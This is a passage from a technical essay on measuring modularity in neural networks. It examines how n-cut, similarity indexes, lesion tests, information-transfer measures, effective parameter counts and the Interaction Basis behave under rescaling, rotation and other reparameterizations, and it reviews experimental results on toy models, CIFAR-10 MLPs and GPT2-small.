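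The extreme cases do not determine how to score the networks in between, such as whether one strong connection between modules is worse than two weak ones. Bushnaq and colleagues derive an answer from free directions, the weight changes that leave the network's outputs on the data the same. If two modules do not interact, moving along a free direction in one cannot affect the free directions in the other, so the network's total is the sum of the two modules' counts. But if a variable in the first module feeds the second through a weight w, some of the first module's free directions are no longer free, because they would change that variable.

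How much freedom the connection removes depends on w and on ε, the loss treated as noise. A weight of √ε or less removes none, a weight of 1 removes the full amount, and a weight in between removes a fraction 1 − 2 log w / log ε of it. With ε = 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 removes half, so two connections of 0.1 remove as much freedom as one of 1. In the numerator of the n-cut, they would add up to only 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose searching for the partition that minimizes the sum of these logarithms between modules. They call the formula a rough approximation, as it assumes that the connections act independently and would all remove equal amounts at full strength.

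### When invariance goes too far

A measure can also be invariant to too much. Consider a deep linear network

f(x) = W_L … W_2 W_1 x,

in which every hidden layer has n units, L is at least 3 and all the matrices are square and invertible. Any invertible change of basis in a hidden layer is a reparameterization, so every hidden basis is free. Suppose that a measure treats all these bases as equivalent and scores the network in whichever one makes it look most modular.

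The singular value decomposition writes the total map W = W_L … W_1 as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. One can choose the hidden bases so that the weights become

W_1 = Vᵀ, W_2 = Σ, W_3 = … = W_{L−1} = I, W_L = U.

To reach these weights, multiply the activations of layer l by the product of the new matrices up to l times the inverse of the product of the old ones. The network still computes W, but the graph between its first and last hidden layers now consists of n separate chains. Any grouping that keeps the chains whole has an n-cut of 0 there. This works for every invertible W. (If some matrices are singular, some chains begin or end partway through the network, but they remain separate.)

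A network in which each output depends on one input therefore looks the same between its hidden layers as one in which every output depends on every input. The two differ only in Vᵀ and U, which make up a smaller share of the graph as depth grows. For example, let y1 = 0.71(x1 + x2) and y2 = 0.71(x1 − x2). As a single layer, this map has four edges of equal strength and an n-cut of 1. Because the map is a rotation or reflection, a ten-layer version can use the identity for its first nine matrices and do all the mixing in the tenth. Its best split into two groups then has an n-cut of 0.10.

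Bushnaq and colleagues construct a hidden basis from a network's activations and gradients, and show in an appendix that for deep linear networks, every transition between layers is the identity in this basis. They regard this as correct, because a linear layer only passes variables on and computes nothing new. This is reasonable, but it implies that these layers should add nothing to a modularity score. If a score counts them as perfectly modular, adding more of them makes a network score higher.

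Allowing only rotations leaves more structure to measure, because rotations can make one matrix between hidden layers diagonal but usually not two in a row. The axes of the layer between W_2 and W_3 would have to diagonalize both W_2W_2ᵀ and W_3ᵀW_3, which generally have different eigenvectors. Training can make this possible, since gradient flow in a linear network keeps W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ constant. If the weights start close to zero, W_2W_2ᵀ and W_3ᵀW_3 stay nearly equal, and rotations are enough to separate the network into chains.

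### The same limit in comparing representations

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues met this problem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) when looking for a way to compare the activations of two layers. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of p neurons. A similarity index s(X, Z) compares X with another layer's activations Z. The next layer could undo any invertible linear map of the activations, so one might want the index to be invariant to all such maps, with s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible A.

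Such an index cannot distinguish between layers that are at least as wide as the number of inputs if their activation matrices have rank n, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Let X and Y be two such matrices. If p is larger than n, add p − n rows to each to make invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z), whatever the networks compute.

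Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching a layer's axes therefore changes what the network learns, but rotating them does not if the starting weights are distributed the same way in every direction. They tested several indexes on ten CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, checking how often each index rated a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in another network. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which is invariant to all invertible maps, matched the layers correctly 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. Centred kernel alignment, which is invariant only to rotations and to scaling all the activations together, did so 99.3% of the time. But all the indexes passed the test on transformers, so the size of the gap depends on the architecture.

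Kornblith and colleagues point out that an index invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual axes is invariant to every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition builds any such map from a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. In a transformer with ReLU neurons, rescaling acts on the neurons and rotation acts on the residual stream, so a modularity measure can be invariant to both without being invariant to every invertible map. In a linear layer, both act on the same coordinates, so no division of those coordinates into modules can be meaningful.

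Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is invariant even to nonlinear transformations, as long as they are invertible. Kornblith and colleagues note that in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the total information in the input. As a similarity measure, it would therefore give every pair of layers the same score.

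### Does modularity belong to the function or to the implementation?

A small test case separates the two possibilities. Take a network that computes

y1 = ReLU(x1), y2 = ReLU(x2)

with one hidden neuron for each output. Its graph consists of two separate chains, so its n-cut is 0. Now add two hidden neurons, h3 and h4, that both compute ReLU(x1 + x2). Let h3 add its value to both outputs and h4 subtract its value from both. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the best split into two groups now has an n-cut of 0.67.

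A continuous path of weights connects the two networks without changing the function, although permutations and rescalings cannot turn one into the other. The path starts with h3 and h4 as dead neurons whose weights are all zero. Their incoming weights first rise to 1, which has no effect while their outgoing weights are zero. The outgoing weights of h3 then rise from 0 to 1 while those of h4 fall from 0 to −1.

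If modularity is a property of the function, both networks should score the same. This seems consistent with the rest of the list, since one reason for ignoring scale and dead neurons was that they do not affect the outputs, and neither do h3 and h4 together. A procedure by Bushnaq and colleagues would also treat the pair as redundant. When one neuron's activation is a linear combination of others on the training data, the procedure transfers that neuron's outgoing weights to the others and sets the originals to zero. Here it would add h4's outgoing weights to h3's, and the two sets would cancel, leaving neither neuron connected to the outputs.

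If applied fully, however, this view ignores everything inside the network. In the linear case, only W would count. Any two networks that compute the same function would also need the same score, and no known efficient method can decide, for every pair of ReLU networks, whether they compute the same function.

In software engineering, modularity is a property of a program's implementation. Jackson (2026), in the slides *modularity in software*, describes it as a relation between the structure of the code and the structure of the problem. Conflation occurs when one module serves two functions, and fragmentation when one function is spread over two modules. The benefits he lists are coding modules independently, reusing them and keeping changes local. All three concern people who write or edit the program, and two programs with identical outputs can differ in all of them.

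The same applies to the two networks. Deleting h3 from the larger network changes both outputs for the input (1, 1) from 1 to −1, while deleting a hidden neuron from the simpler network affects only one output. Anyone who prunes or edits the larger network has to account for the connections through h3 and h4, even though their effects cancel.

The implementation is the better thing to score for interpretability, because interpretability takes a particular network apart. But anyone doing that here would soon notice that h3 and h4 cancel, and would set them aside. Scoring a network both as it stands and after removing such redundancies would therefore be useful, since the difference indicates how much of its entanglement can be removed.

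### Three ways to achieve invariance

**Canonical forms.** One can choose a representative from each orbit by a fixed rule and score that, as Filan and colleagues do when they fix incoming norms. The rule is a convention, and the previous sections showed that different conventions can put the same neuron in different modules. A rule can also jump. Consider three-layer linear networks that compute these two maps, with a semicolon separating the rows:

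[1.001 0; 0 1] and [1 0.001; 0.001 1].

No entry differs by more than 0.001. If the rule uses the singular value decomposition, as above, the first network becomes two separate chains with an n-cut of 0. The singular vectors of the second lie at 45° to the axes, so all entries of its first and last matrices are about 0.71 in size, and its best two-way split has an n-cut of 0.52. The identity matrix has equal singular values, so the rule does not determine a basis for it. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same limit for their basis. Invertible changes of the hidden coordinates change it only by reflections, unless a matrix used to construct it has repeated eigenvalues. A variant of this basis gave modular and interpretable results on toy models but was much less useful on language models.

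Removing redundant neurons similarly requires choosing which ones to remove. If x1 and x2 are never negative, then ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), so any one of the neurons computing these three values is a combination of the other two. Removing the neuron for x1 + x2 leaves two separate chains, but removing the neuron for x1 instead leaves y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), so both outputs depend on the neuron for x2.

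One can avoid choosing a representative by building the graph from quantities that are the same everywhere on the orbit, such as route products or virtual weights, but one still has to choose the quantity. If an edge strength is invariant, so are its square and its logarithm, and the three can produce different groups. The symmetries don't determine which one to use. Bushnaq and colleagues try to justify their logarithmic formula by how connections limit a module's freedom to change.

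**Optimizing over the orbit.** The score can also be the lowest n-cut that any reparameterization of the network achieves. This is invariant because every point on an orbit has the same set of reparameterizations. But if rescaling is among them, the score is useless, because every ReLU network with one hidden layer and at least two hidden neurons that have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights counts as perfectly modular. In such a network, we can multiply the incoming weights of one of these neurons by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, and do the reverse for all the other hidden neurons. If we group the first neuron with the inputs and the others with the outputs, then as c grows, the weights inside the groups grow without limit and those between them shrink toward zero, so the n-cut approaches 0.

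The search must therefore fix the scales first and cover only rotations, which keep lengths bounded. It may still miss the best basis, so its result is only an upper bound on the lowest n-cut. Searching over many bases, like searching over many partitions, can also find apparent structure that comes from chance patterns in the weights. The shuffled copies used for comparison must go through the same search, or the comparison will favor the trained network.

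## Do measures based on behaviour instead of weights avoid the problem?

Rescaling or rotating a network's hidden units in ways that preserve its outputs cannot change a quantity computed only from those outputs. But a modularity measure has to divide the inside of the network into parts, and the outputs alone do not determine the division. Behavioural measures therefore also use the activations of hidden units, or how altering those units changes the outputs, and both can depend on the choice of units.

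### Clustering neurons by what drives them or what they affect

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, group the neurons of a hidden layer by what they do instead of by their weights. They compute a similarity S_ij for every pair of neurons, use it as the edge strength, and search for the partition with the highest Q. They try four similarities, each averaged over test inputs and then made positive:

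- **Covariance:** how strongly the activations h_i and h_j vary together across inputs.
- **Input sensitivity:** the dot product of the gradients of h_i and h_j with respect to the network's input.
- **Output sensitivity:** the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to h_i and h_j.
- **Loss Hessian:** the second derivative of the loss with respect to h_i and h_j.

Covariance and input sensitivity are called upstream measures because they depend on how the inputs drive the neurons. Output sensitivity and the loss Hessian are called downstream measures.

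Permuting the neurons only relabels the similarities, but rescaling changes them. If h_i becomes c_i·h_i, the upstream similarities are multiplied by c_i·c_j. The downstream ones are divided by the same factor, because a neuron with twice the activation has half the effect per unit of activation. Lange and colleagues also use a normalized version of each measure, S_ij / √(S_ii·S_jj), to keep a few highly variable neurons from dominating the score. The scaling factors cancel in this version, so rescaling leaves the similarities unchanged, except where the denominator falls below a small floor that prevents division by zero.

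Neither version is invariant to rotating the layer itself, which a linear layer allows. For example, if two uncorrelated units have variances 4 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of size 1.5, so the size of their correlation rises to 0.6. Rotating a transformer's residual stream, however, does not affect similarities between MLP neurons, because it changes neither the neurons' activations nor their effects on the output.

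Measures based on covariance and measures based on output sensitivity each ignore one kind of dead neuron but can count the other. A ReLU neuron that never fires has zero covariance with every other neuron, but its output sensitivity can still be large because its outgoing weights would affect the output if it did fire. A neuron with no outgoing weights has zero output sensitivity, but its covariance with other neurons can be large.

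Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons on MNIST, varying dropout and the L1 and L2 penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Dropout raised Q more than any other regularizer, especially for the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The L2 penalty also raised Q, although they had expected almost no effect, and the L1 penalty had less effect than they had expected.

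Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that it raised Q by making the neurons in each cluster behave almost identically, which has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. They suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found lower n-cuts in networks trained with dropout.

Copying neurons can produce a high modularity score without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a layer has eight uncorrelated neurons, so its correlation graph has no edges. If we replace each neuron with two identical copies that have half the original outgoing weights, the graph becomes eight separate pairs. Each pair holds 1/8 of the edge weight and 1/8 of the edge ends, so Q = 8 × (1/8 − 1/64) = 0.875. Normalizing does not prevent this, because copying is not a rescaling.

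The upstream and downstream measures also put neurons into different clusters. Two upstream measures usually gave similar clusters, as did two downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters agreed little with each other. The same disagreement appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Normalizing a measure usually changed its clusters little, which suggests that uneven neuron scales were not a large problem in these networks. The choice between upstream and downstream measures matters more, and it resembles the earlier choice between fixing incoming and outgoing norms. A neuron can be grouped with some neurons because of what drives it and with others because of what it affects, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer either grouping.

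### Removing neurons

A lesion experiment sets a neuron's activation to zero and measures how the outputs change. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron i adds v_i·σ(w_i · x + b_i) to the output, where w_i holds its incoming weights and v_i its outgoing weights. Removing the neuron removes exactly this term. A permutation gives the term a different index. For a ReLU neuron, rescaling turns it into

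(v_i/c)·ReLU(c·w_i · x + c·b_i) = v_i·ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

so the lesion has the same effect as before. Setting the activation to zero is not safe for every symmetry, though. The earlier sigmoid symmetry replaces s(z) with 1 − s(z), flips the sign of v_i and adds the old v_i to the next layer's bias. Zeroing the neuron then leaves v_i behind in the bias, whereas zeroing the original neuron leaves nothing. Replacing the activation with its average over the data avoids this, because both versions then contribute v_i times the average of s(z).

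A linear layer with two units can pass its inputs through unchanged, so that y1 = x1 and y2 = x2. Removing the first unit sets y1 to 0 and leaves y2 unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the units carry 0.71(x1 − x2) and 0.71(x1 + x2), and the next matrix undoes the rotation. Removing the first unit now makes both outputs equal to (x1 + x2)/2. For the input (3, 1), removing the first unit gives (0, 1) before the rotation and (2, 2) after it.

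Both experiments measure behaviour, but they give different results because they remove different directions from the same space. Removing the direction that corresponds to the original first unit after the rotation would give (0, 1) again. A lesion test can therefore be based entirely on behaviour and still depend on the basis, because the experimenter has to choose which direction to remove.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters of neurons in this way. They built one graph from absolute weights, as Filan and colleagues had done, and another from the squared rank correlations between neurons' activations before the ReLU. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change their ranks, so rescaling leaves the correlation graph unchanged but can change the weight graph. After clustering, they split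 each cluster by layer, disconnected each resulting group of neurons, and compared the drop in test accuracy with the drops from disconnecting 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

They report two summaries. The Fisher statistic averages the negative logarithm of each group's percentile among the random groups, so it rises when unusually many groups are far more important than random ones. By chance it would be 0.98. The effect measure compares each group with the average random group, and a value above 1 means the clustered groups mattered more. The table gives both for clusters found in the weight graph of the whole network.

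| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Clustering therefore finds some groups that matter a great deal, but in three of the five networks the typical group mattered less than a random one. Results from the correlation graph were not clearly better or worse than those from the weight graph. This is mild evidence that neuron scales did not spoil the weight-based clusters in these networks, though Hod and colleagues did not rescale any network to check.

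They also tested whether the neurons in a group respond to the same features. Lesioning a group rarely harmed particular classes more than lesioning a random group did. A second test, which gave more positive results, searches for an image that maximizes the sum of the group's absolute pre-ReLU activations and scores the group by the largest sum it can find. On the CIFAR-10 network, groups from the correlation graph had effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38.

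Unlike the lesion test, this score depends on rescaling. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes its contribution to the sum 100 times larger, which gives any group that contains it an advantage over the random groups that don't. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation over the data would remove this dependence. Hod and colleagues caution that neither kind of test identifies the sub-task that a group performs.

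### Measuring the information that modules exchange

Correlations cannot show whether one neuron sends anything to another. The Alignment Forum series that set out four constraints on modularity measures also proposes a measure intended to detect this. Mutual information, the number of bits that two variables have in common, is not enough because it can be high between modules that never communicate. Suppose one module counts the ducks in an image and another separately counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training data, the two counts share information although neither module receives anything from the other.

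Subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input A does not help, because in a feedforward network the result is always zero. B and C are deterministic functions of A, so they also share with A everything they share with each other. Zero is the wrong answer when C uses B's output. For example, suppose A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to A. C receives a result that it would otherwise have to compute, but the formula still gives zero communication because B's result can be predicted from A.

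The proposal is to intervene. One first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. One then runs it again while setting B to values drawn from the same distribution but unrelated to the current input, and records how C responds. The information sent from B to C is

Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)],

where do(B = b) means that the experimenter sets B to b. In the duck example, setting one count does not affect the other, so P(c | do(B = b)) equals P(c) and the sum is 0.

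This quantity is invariant under more transformations than the lesion test. It depends only on which values of B lead to which values of C, so any one-to-one relabelling of either variable's values, such as rescaling or a sign flip, leaves it unchanged. If B and C stand for the joint activations of whole modules, so does any invertible map within a module. A rotation that mixes units from different modules can change it. In the linear layer above, the module that contains the first unit and y1 has no effect on y2, but after the rotation, setting the first unit changes both outputs. In practice, the method sorts continuous activations into about ten buckets, which preserves invariance under rescaling only if the buckets scale with the activations.

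The proposal turns this into a modularity score by taking the average information exchanged between two modules, over all ways of dividing the network in two, and dividing it by the minimum. If any division produces two modules that exchange nothing, the minimum is zero and the score is undefined. Divisions that cut off only a few neurons also need some correction, because small groups send little information anyway, but the proposal doesn't specify which one. According to the proposal, the formula comes from intuition, has no proof, and was checked only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

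### Counting effective parameters

Instead of choosing units to remove, one can ask how many ways the weights can change without changing the network's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues define the behavioural loss of weights θ relative to the trained weights θ* as

L_B(θ) = average over training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

The behavioural loss is always zero at θ*, and it is zero at θ only if θ gives the same outputs as θ* on all the training inputs. This avoids two problems with the ordinary training loss: it can be equal for two networks that make different mistakes, and θ* may not be at one of its minima.

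Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near θ* whose behavioural loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is

N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

If the loss rises quadratically in each of k parameters and doesn't depend on the others, each of the k can move a distance proportional to √ε before the loss rises by ε. V therefore grows as ε^(k/2), and N_eff equals k. As ε goes to zero, half of N_eff approaches the local learning coefficient, which singular learning theory uses to measure how much the parameters can vary around a solution with little change in loss.

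Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε above zero because a trained network is an algorithm plus some noise, and requiring exact equality would treat the noise as part of the function. The effective parameter count depends on ε. For a single parameter w with loss c²w² + w⁴, the count is 1 when ε is small enough for the quadratic term to dominate, and 1/2 when the quartic term dominates. With c = 0.1, the change happens at a loss of about 0.0001. How to choose ε is an open problem. They suggest matching it to the question, for example by using the variation between training runs with different seeds.

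*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proves that the coefficient stays the same after any smooth change of the weights that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Such a change can stretch or shrink volumes near θ*, but only by factors between two positive constants, so it cannot alter the power of ε that governs V as ε goes to zero. Reparameterizations preserve the network's outputs and therefore the behavioural loss, so the invariance covers permutations, rescalings, rotations and nonlinear reparameterizations.

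The invariance proof does not apply at a fixed ε, because reparameterization can change V(ε), the volume of the low-loss region. If a reparameterization multiplies all volumes by the same number, as every linear one does, that number drops out of d log V / dε and N_eff(ε) stays the same. A nonlinear one may stretch some parts of the region more than others, and N_eff(ε) can then change.

Even rescaling leaves N_eff unchanged only if one also transforms the neighbourhood in which one measures the volume. Take a neuron that computes v·ReLU(w·x), with the single training input x = 1 and v·w = 1, and let each weight vary by up to 0.5 in either direction. At ε = 0.25, N_eff is 0.72 if w = v = 1, but 1.00 if w = 10 and v = 0.1. Practical estimates face a related difficulty. Nobody can compute V directly in millions of dimensions, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* estimates the coefficient from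 weights sampled near the solution, using a setting that controls how far the samples may stray. The paper's experiments support the conjecture that this estimate equals the true coefficient under suitable settings.

Two models that compute the same function can have different effective parameter counts, even though the count is invariant. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table for addition modulo p, which has a separate entry for every pair of inputs, with a single rule that all pairs share. Both give identical probabilities for every input. The table allows p²(p − 1) independent small changes to its predictions and the shared rule allows only p − 1, or 100 and 4 for p = 5. In these two cases, the local learning coefficient is half the number of independent changes, so the effective counts also differ by a factor of p².

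The number of independent changes depends on which changes one permits. Lžičař trained an ordinary MLP on the task for p = 5 and found 100 independent changes when all its weights could vary, but 4 when he kept only changes of the shared kind. Untrained networks gave the same counts, so the counts are not evidence that training had produced a shared rule. He proves that smooth changes of coordinates, dead parameters and duplicated parameters do not affect the count. The result still depends on which changes are permitted, much as the result of a lesion test depends on which units are removed.

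### From free directions to modules

Bushnaq and colleagues use this count to argue that training favours modular networks. When the weights between two modules are fixed at zero, the behavioural loss is a sum of one term for each module, so the free directions of the modules add up. Connections between modules tend to remove some of these directions. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with more freedom, so, other things being equal, training should favour modules with few connections between them.

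Free directions, which individually leave the loss unchanged, can interfere with each other. With the loss w1²·w2² at the point (0, 0), changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Two directions look free, but the weights have only one degree of freedom.

Bushnaq and colleagues hold the connecting weights fixed in this argument, and they acknowledge that letting the weights vary could add free directions they have not counted. A task may also have no good modular solution, or many more non-modular solutions than modular ones. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage in effective parameters, but they have not ruled out such an advantage.

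Their module-finding metric, which sums logarithms of connection strengths, is based on how tightly each connection constrains the weights. If a variable reaches the other module through a weight w, an error in the variable adds w² times the squared error to the loss. The loss therefore stays below ε only if the squared error is below ε/w², so a weaker connection is a looser constraint. Counting degrees of freedom at the cutoff ε/w² gives the fraction 1 − 2 log w / log ε from the previous section.

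The best partition can depend on ε. Suppose one division of a network cuts a single connection of strength 1 and another cuts three connections of strength 0.1. At ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 1 for the first division and 1.5 for the second, so the first is better because its value is lower. At ε = 0.01, connections of strength 0.1 count as zero, so the second division has a value of 0 and is better. The formula also has no counterpart to the volumes in the n-cut. Putting everything in one group gives a value of 0, and splitting off a single weakly connected node gives a low value, so a usable version would need a rule against such divisions.

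The metric also lacks the invariance of the quantity it is based on. In the earlier three-neuron example, h3 has edges of strength c and 1/c. Applying the formula to the raw weights with ε = 0.0001 gives both edges a cost of 1 when c = 1. When c = 10, the cost is 1.5 for cutting x1–h3 and 0.5 for cutting h3–y2, so h3 joins x1, as it did with the n-cut. The formula assumes that all connections would remove equal amounts of freedom at full strength, which makes sense only if the variables have comparable scales. Bushnaq and colleagues intend the formula for a graph in the hidden basis from the previous section, which they call the Interaction Basis, so any invariance of the result has to come from that basis.

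The formula itself appears to be untested on trained networks, but later work has taken up other parts of the idea. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for vectors in weight space that one can remove on some inputs without harm. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that networks have additional free directions on subsets of their data.

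In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) use the behavioural loss to measure redundancy. They trained networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed teacher network, and counted how many of the weight directions that most affect behaviour they needed to recover each network's performance. The count grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron until the networks were as wide as the teacher, and by 1.7 after that. But the number of parameters that pruning had to keep went on growing. Matveev and colleagues take this difference to suggest that the redundant directions do not line up with individual weights or neurons.

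They also point out that rescaling ReLU neurons changes the leading directions. In the one-neuron example, the behavioural loss rises fastest in the direction that changes w in proportion to v and v in proportion to w. At w = v = 1, this direction involves both weights equally, but at w = 10 and v = 0.1 it lies almost entirely along v. The direction in which rescaling moves the weights is free at both points, so a method that counts free directions gets the same number at each. A method that keeps only the leading directions can get different results.

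## Can one search for the basis in which a network is most modular?

Lesion experiments and neuron graphs depend on which directions in activation space a researcher treats as the units, so a method that finds suitable directions would help. Minimizing the n-cut over all reparameterizations does not work, because rescaling alone can bring the n-cut close to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, instead compute axes from how a layer's activations vary and how much those activations affect later layers, and then look for modules along those axes. Saha and colleagues specify two functions that a network performs and train a change of axes to separate them.

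Both methods work even when the change of axes is not a reparameterization. In a tanh or ReLU layer, no change to the next matrix can undo a rotation applied before the nonlinearity. But once the network has computed a layer's activations, one can write them in any coordinates, edit them there and convert them back. So one can look for rotated modules even in layers where the architecture ties the weights to the neurons.

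### The Interaction Basis

Let f(x) be a layer's activations on input x, and let J(x) be the Jacobian from that layer to the outputs, a matrix whose entry J_kj is the rate at which output k changes with activation j. The Interaction Basis uses two matrices:

G = average over x of f(x) f(x)ᵀ

M = average over x of J(x)ᵀ J(x)

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀGv is the mean squared activation along v, and vᵀMv measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small step along v. If either is zero, the direction does no work on the data, because the activations never vary along it or the outputs do not react to it. The method looks for coordinates in which G and M are both diagonal:

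1. Rotate to the eigenvectors of G, drop any with eigenvalue zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. G is now the identity matrix.
2. Recompute M in these coordinates, rotate to its eigenvectors and again drop any with eigenvalue zero. The identity matrix looks the same after any rotation, so G stays diagonal.
3. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in M, so that the coordinates with the most effect are the largest.

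An invertible change of the layer's coordinates generally alters the basis this procedure finds only by reflections. Suppose we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix R and the next weight matrix by R⁻¹. After step 1, G is the identity for both the old and new activations, so they can differ only by a rotation. Step 2 removes that rotation by turning both to the eigenvectors of M. Permutations, rescalings and rotations are all invertible maps, so the procedure handles all three symmetries that required separate repairs earlier.

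Dropping the zero eigenvalues also removes two of the three freedoms that Bushnaq and colleagues found in trained networks, those from dependent activations and dependent gradients. The basis does not use the third, which comes from synchronized ReLUs. Another construction in the same paper uses synchronized ReLUs to set one connection to zero for each free direction, but it is hard to extend to the approximate dependencies of real networks.

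The choice of G and M comes from the second derivatives of the behavioural loss with respect to the weights. Each derivative is a product of activations and gradients, averaged over the data. Bushnaq and colleagues replace the average of the product with the product of the averages, and ignore second derivatives that involve two different layers. They call these assumptions strong.

### A case where the basis mixes two modules

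The procedure does not explicitly minimize connections between groups. In a deep linear network, the basis separates the hidden layers into chains, but this is not guaranteed in networks with nonlinearities. The small network from earlier, which computes y1 = ReLU(x1) and y2 = ReLU(x2), shows how the basis can fail.

Let x1 and x2 be normally distributed with mean zero. Half of the time, each input affects its own output with slope 1, and otherwise it has no effect, so M is half the identity matrix. Step 1 turns M into half the diagonal matrix of G's eigenvalues. Since this matrix is already diagonal, step 2 requires no rotation, and the axes are the principal components of the inputs, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most.

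If x1 and x2 are independent with variances 4 and 1, the principal axes are x1 and x2, and the two chains stay separate. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the axes are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and each of them affects both outputs. The graph in this new basis is less modular, although the network itself is as modular as before. The axes mix the two chains because x1 and x2 vary together, even though neither influences the other.

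### From axes to a graph

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that takes less computation. It replaces the Jacobian to the outputs with the Jacobian to the next layer's features, starting at the last layer and working backwards. This choice provably gives the fewest connections between two layers for a single input, but they acknowledge that it is a guess for a whole dataset. On the one transformer for which they report both counts, the two versions needed almost the same number of connections to keep the network accurate.

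The nodes of their graph are the new features, and the edges come from integrated gradients, a way of dividing a function's output among its inputs. If F_i gives feature i of the next layer as a function of the current layer's features f, the contribution of feature j on input x is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂f_j)(α f(x)) dα.

The integral averages the slope of F_i as the whole layer scales from zero to its actual value. For a ReLU layer the slope is constant along this path, so A_ij is the slope times the activation. The edge strength is the root-mean-square of A_ij over the data. This graph treats biases as weights from an extra neuron that is always 1, whereas the neuron graph of Filan and colleagues leaves them out.

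Bushnaq and colleagues count the edges that matter by deleting edges from weakest to strongest until performance falls below a threshold. To delete the edge from feature j to feature i, they compute i as if j were zero, while every other feature still receives j's real value. They then search for the partition with the highest Q, giving an edge of strength E the weight log(E/ε), where ε is the strength of the weakest edge the network needs. The logarithm comes from their argument about how connections restrict a module's free directions.

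### What the basis found

As a baseline they used principal components, which take account of how activations vary but not of what the activations affect.

The first test used five one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks tend to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good basis should give features with one frequency each, and good modules should separate the frequencies. The new basis was better than principal components at leaving out unused directions. Among the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP, 3 had incoming connections but no outgoing ones, against 14 for principal components, in total across the five networks. However, the features were not consistently purer. The number dominated by a single frequency was the same in three networks, lower in one and much higher in one.

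The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. In the simplest network, the modules mostly matched the frequencies after the researchers adjusted a setting of the clustering algorithm. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers conclude that their search for modules does not work reliably. This conclusion is weaker than the summary in their theoretical paper, which describes the results on toy models as modular.

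The results were better on five small MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. In every network and layer, the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components did, and about 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, one direction captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which principal components spread over several directions. The direction in the last layer, used alone as a classifier, had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random member of one category above a random member of the other) of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

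Setting this feature to its average value for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction, though some gain is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network information about the true category.

The method largely failed on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to GPT2-small and to Tinystories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. A few others had a rough meaning, such as one that responded most to the first token of surnames and brand names but also to other text. Most had no clear interpretation, and principal components did equally well.

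In both bases they could delete 80% to 95% of the connections across most of GPT2-small's layers before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. The new basis needed slightly fewer connections in some layers, and in the smaller model it consistently needed fewer across the attention and MLP layers. But the graphs remained dense, since 5% of the possible connections between two layers of 768 features is still about 29,000. They found no evidence of modules in either model.

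Their explanation is that a basis can hold no more features than the space has dimensions. If language models use superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, no basis can give each feature its own axis. The experiments do not test this explanation against others, such as a poor choice of axes for correlated features or a lack of modules.

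### Training a map for two named functions

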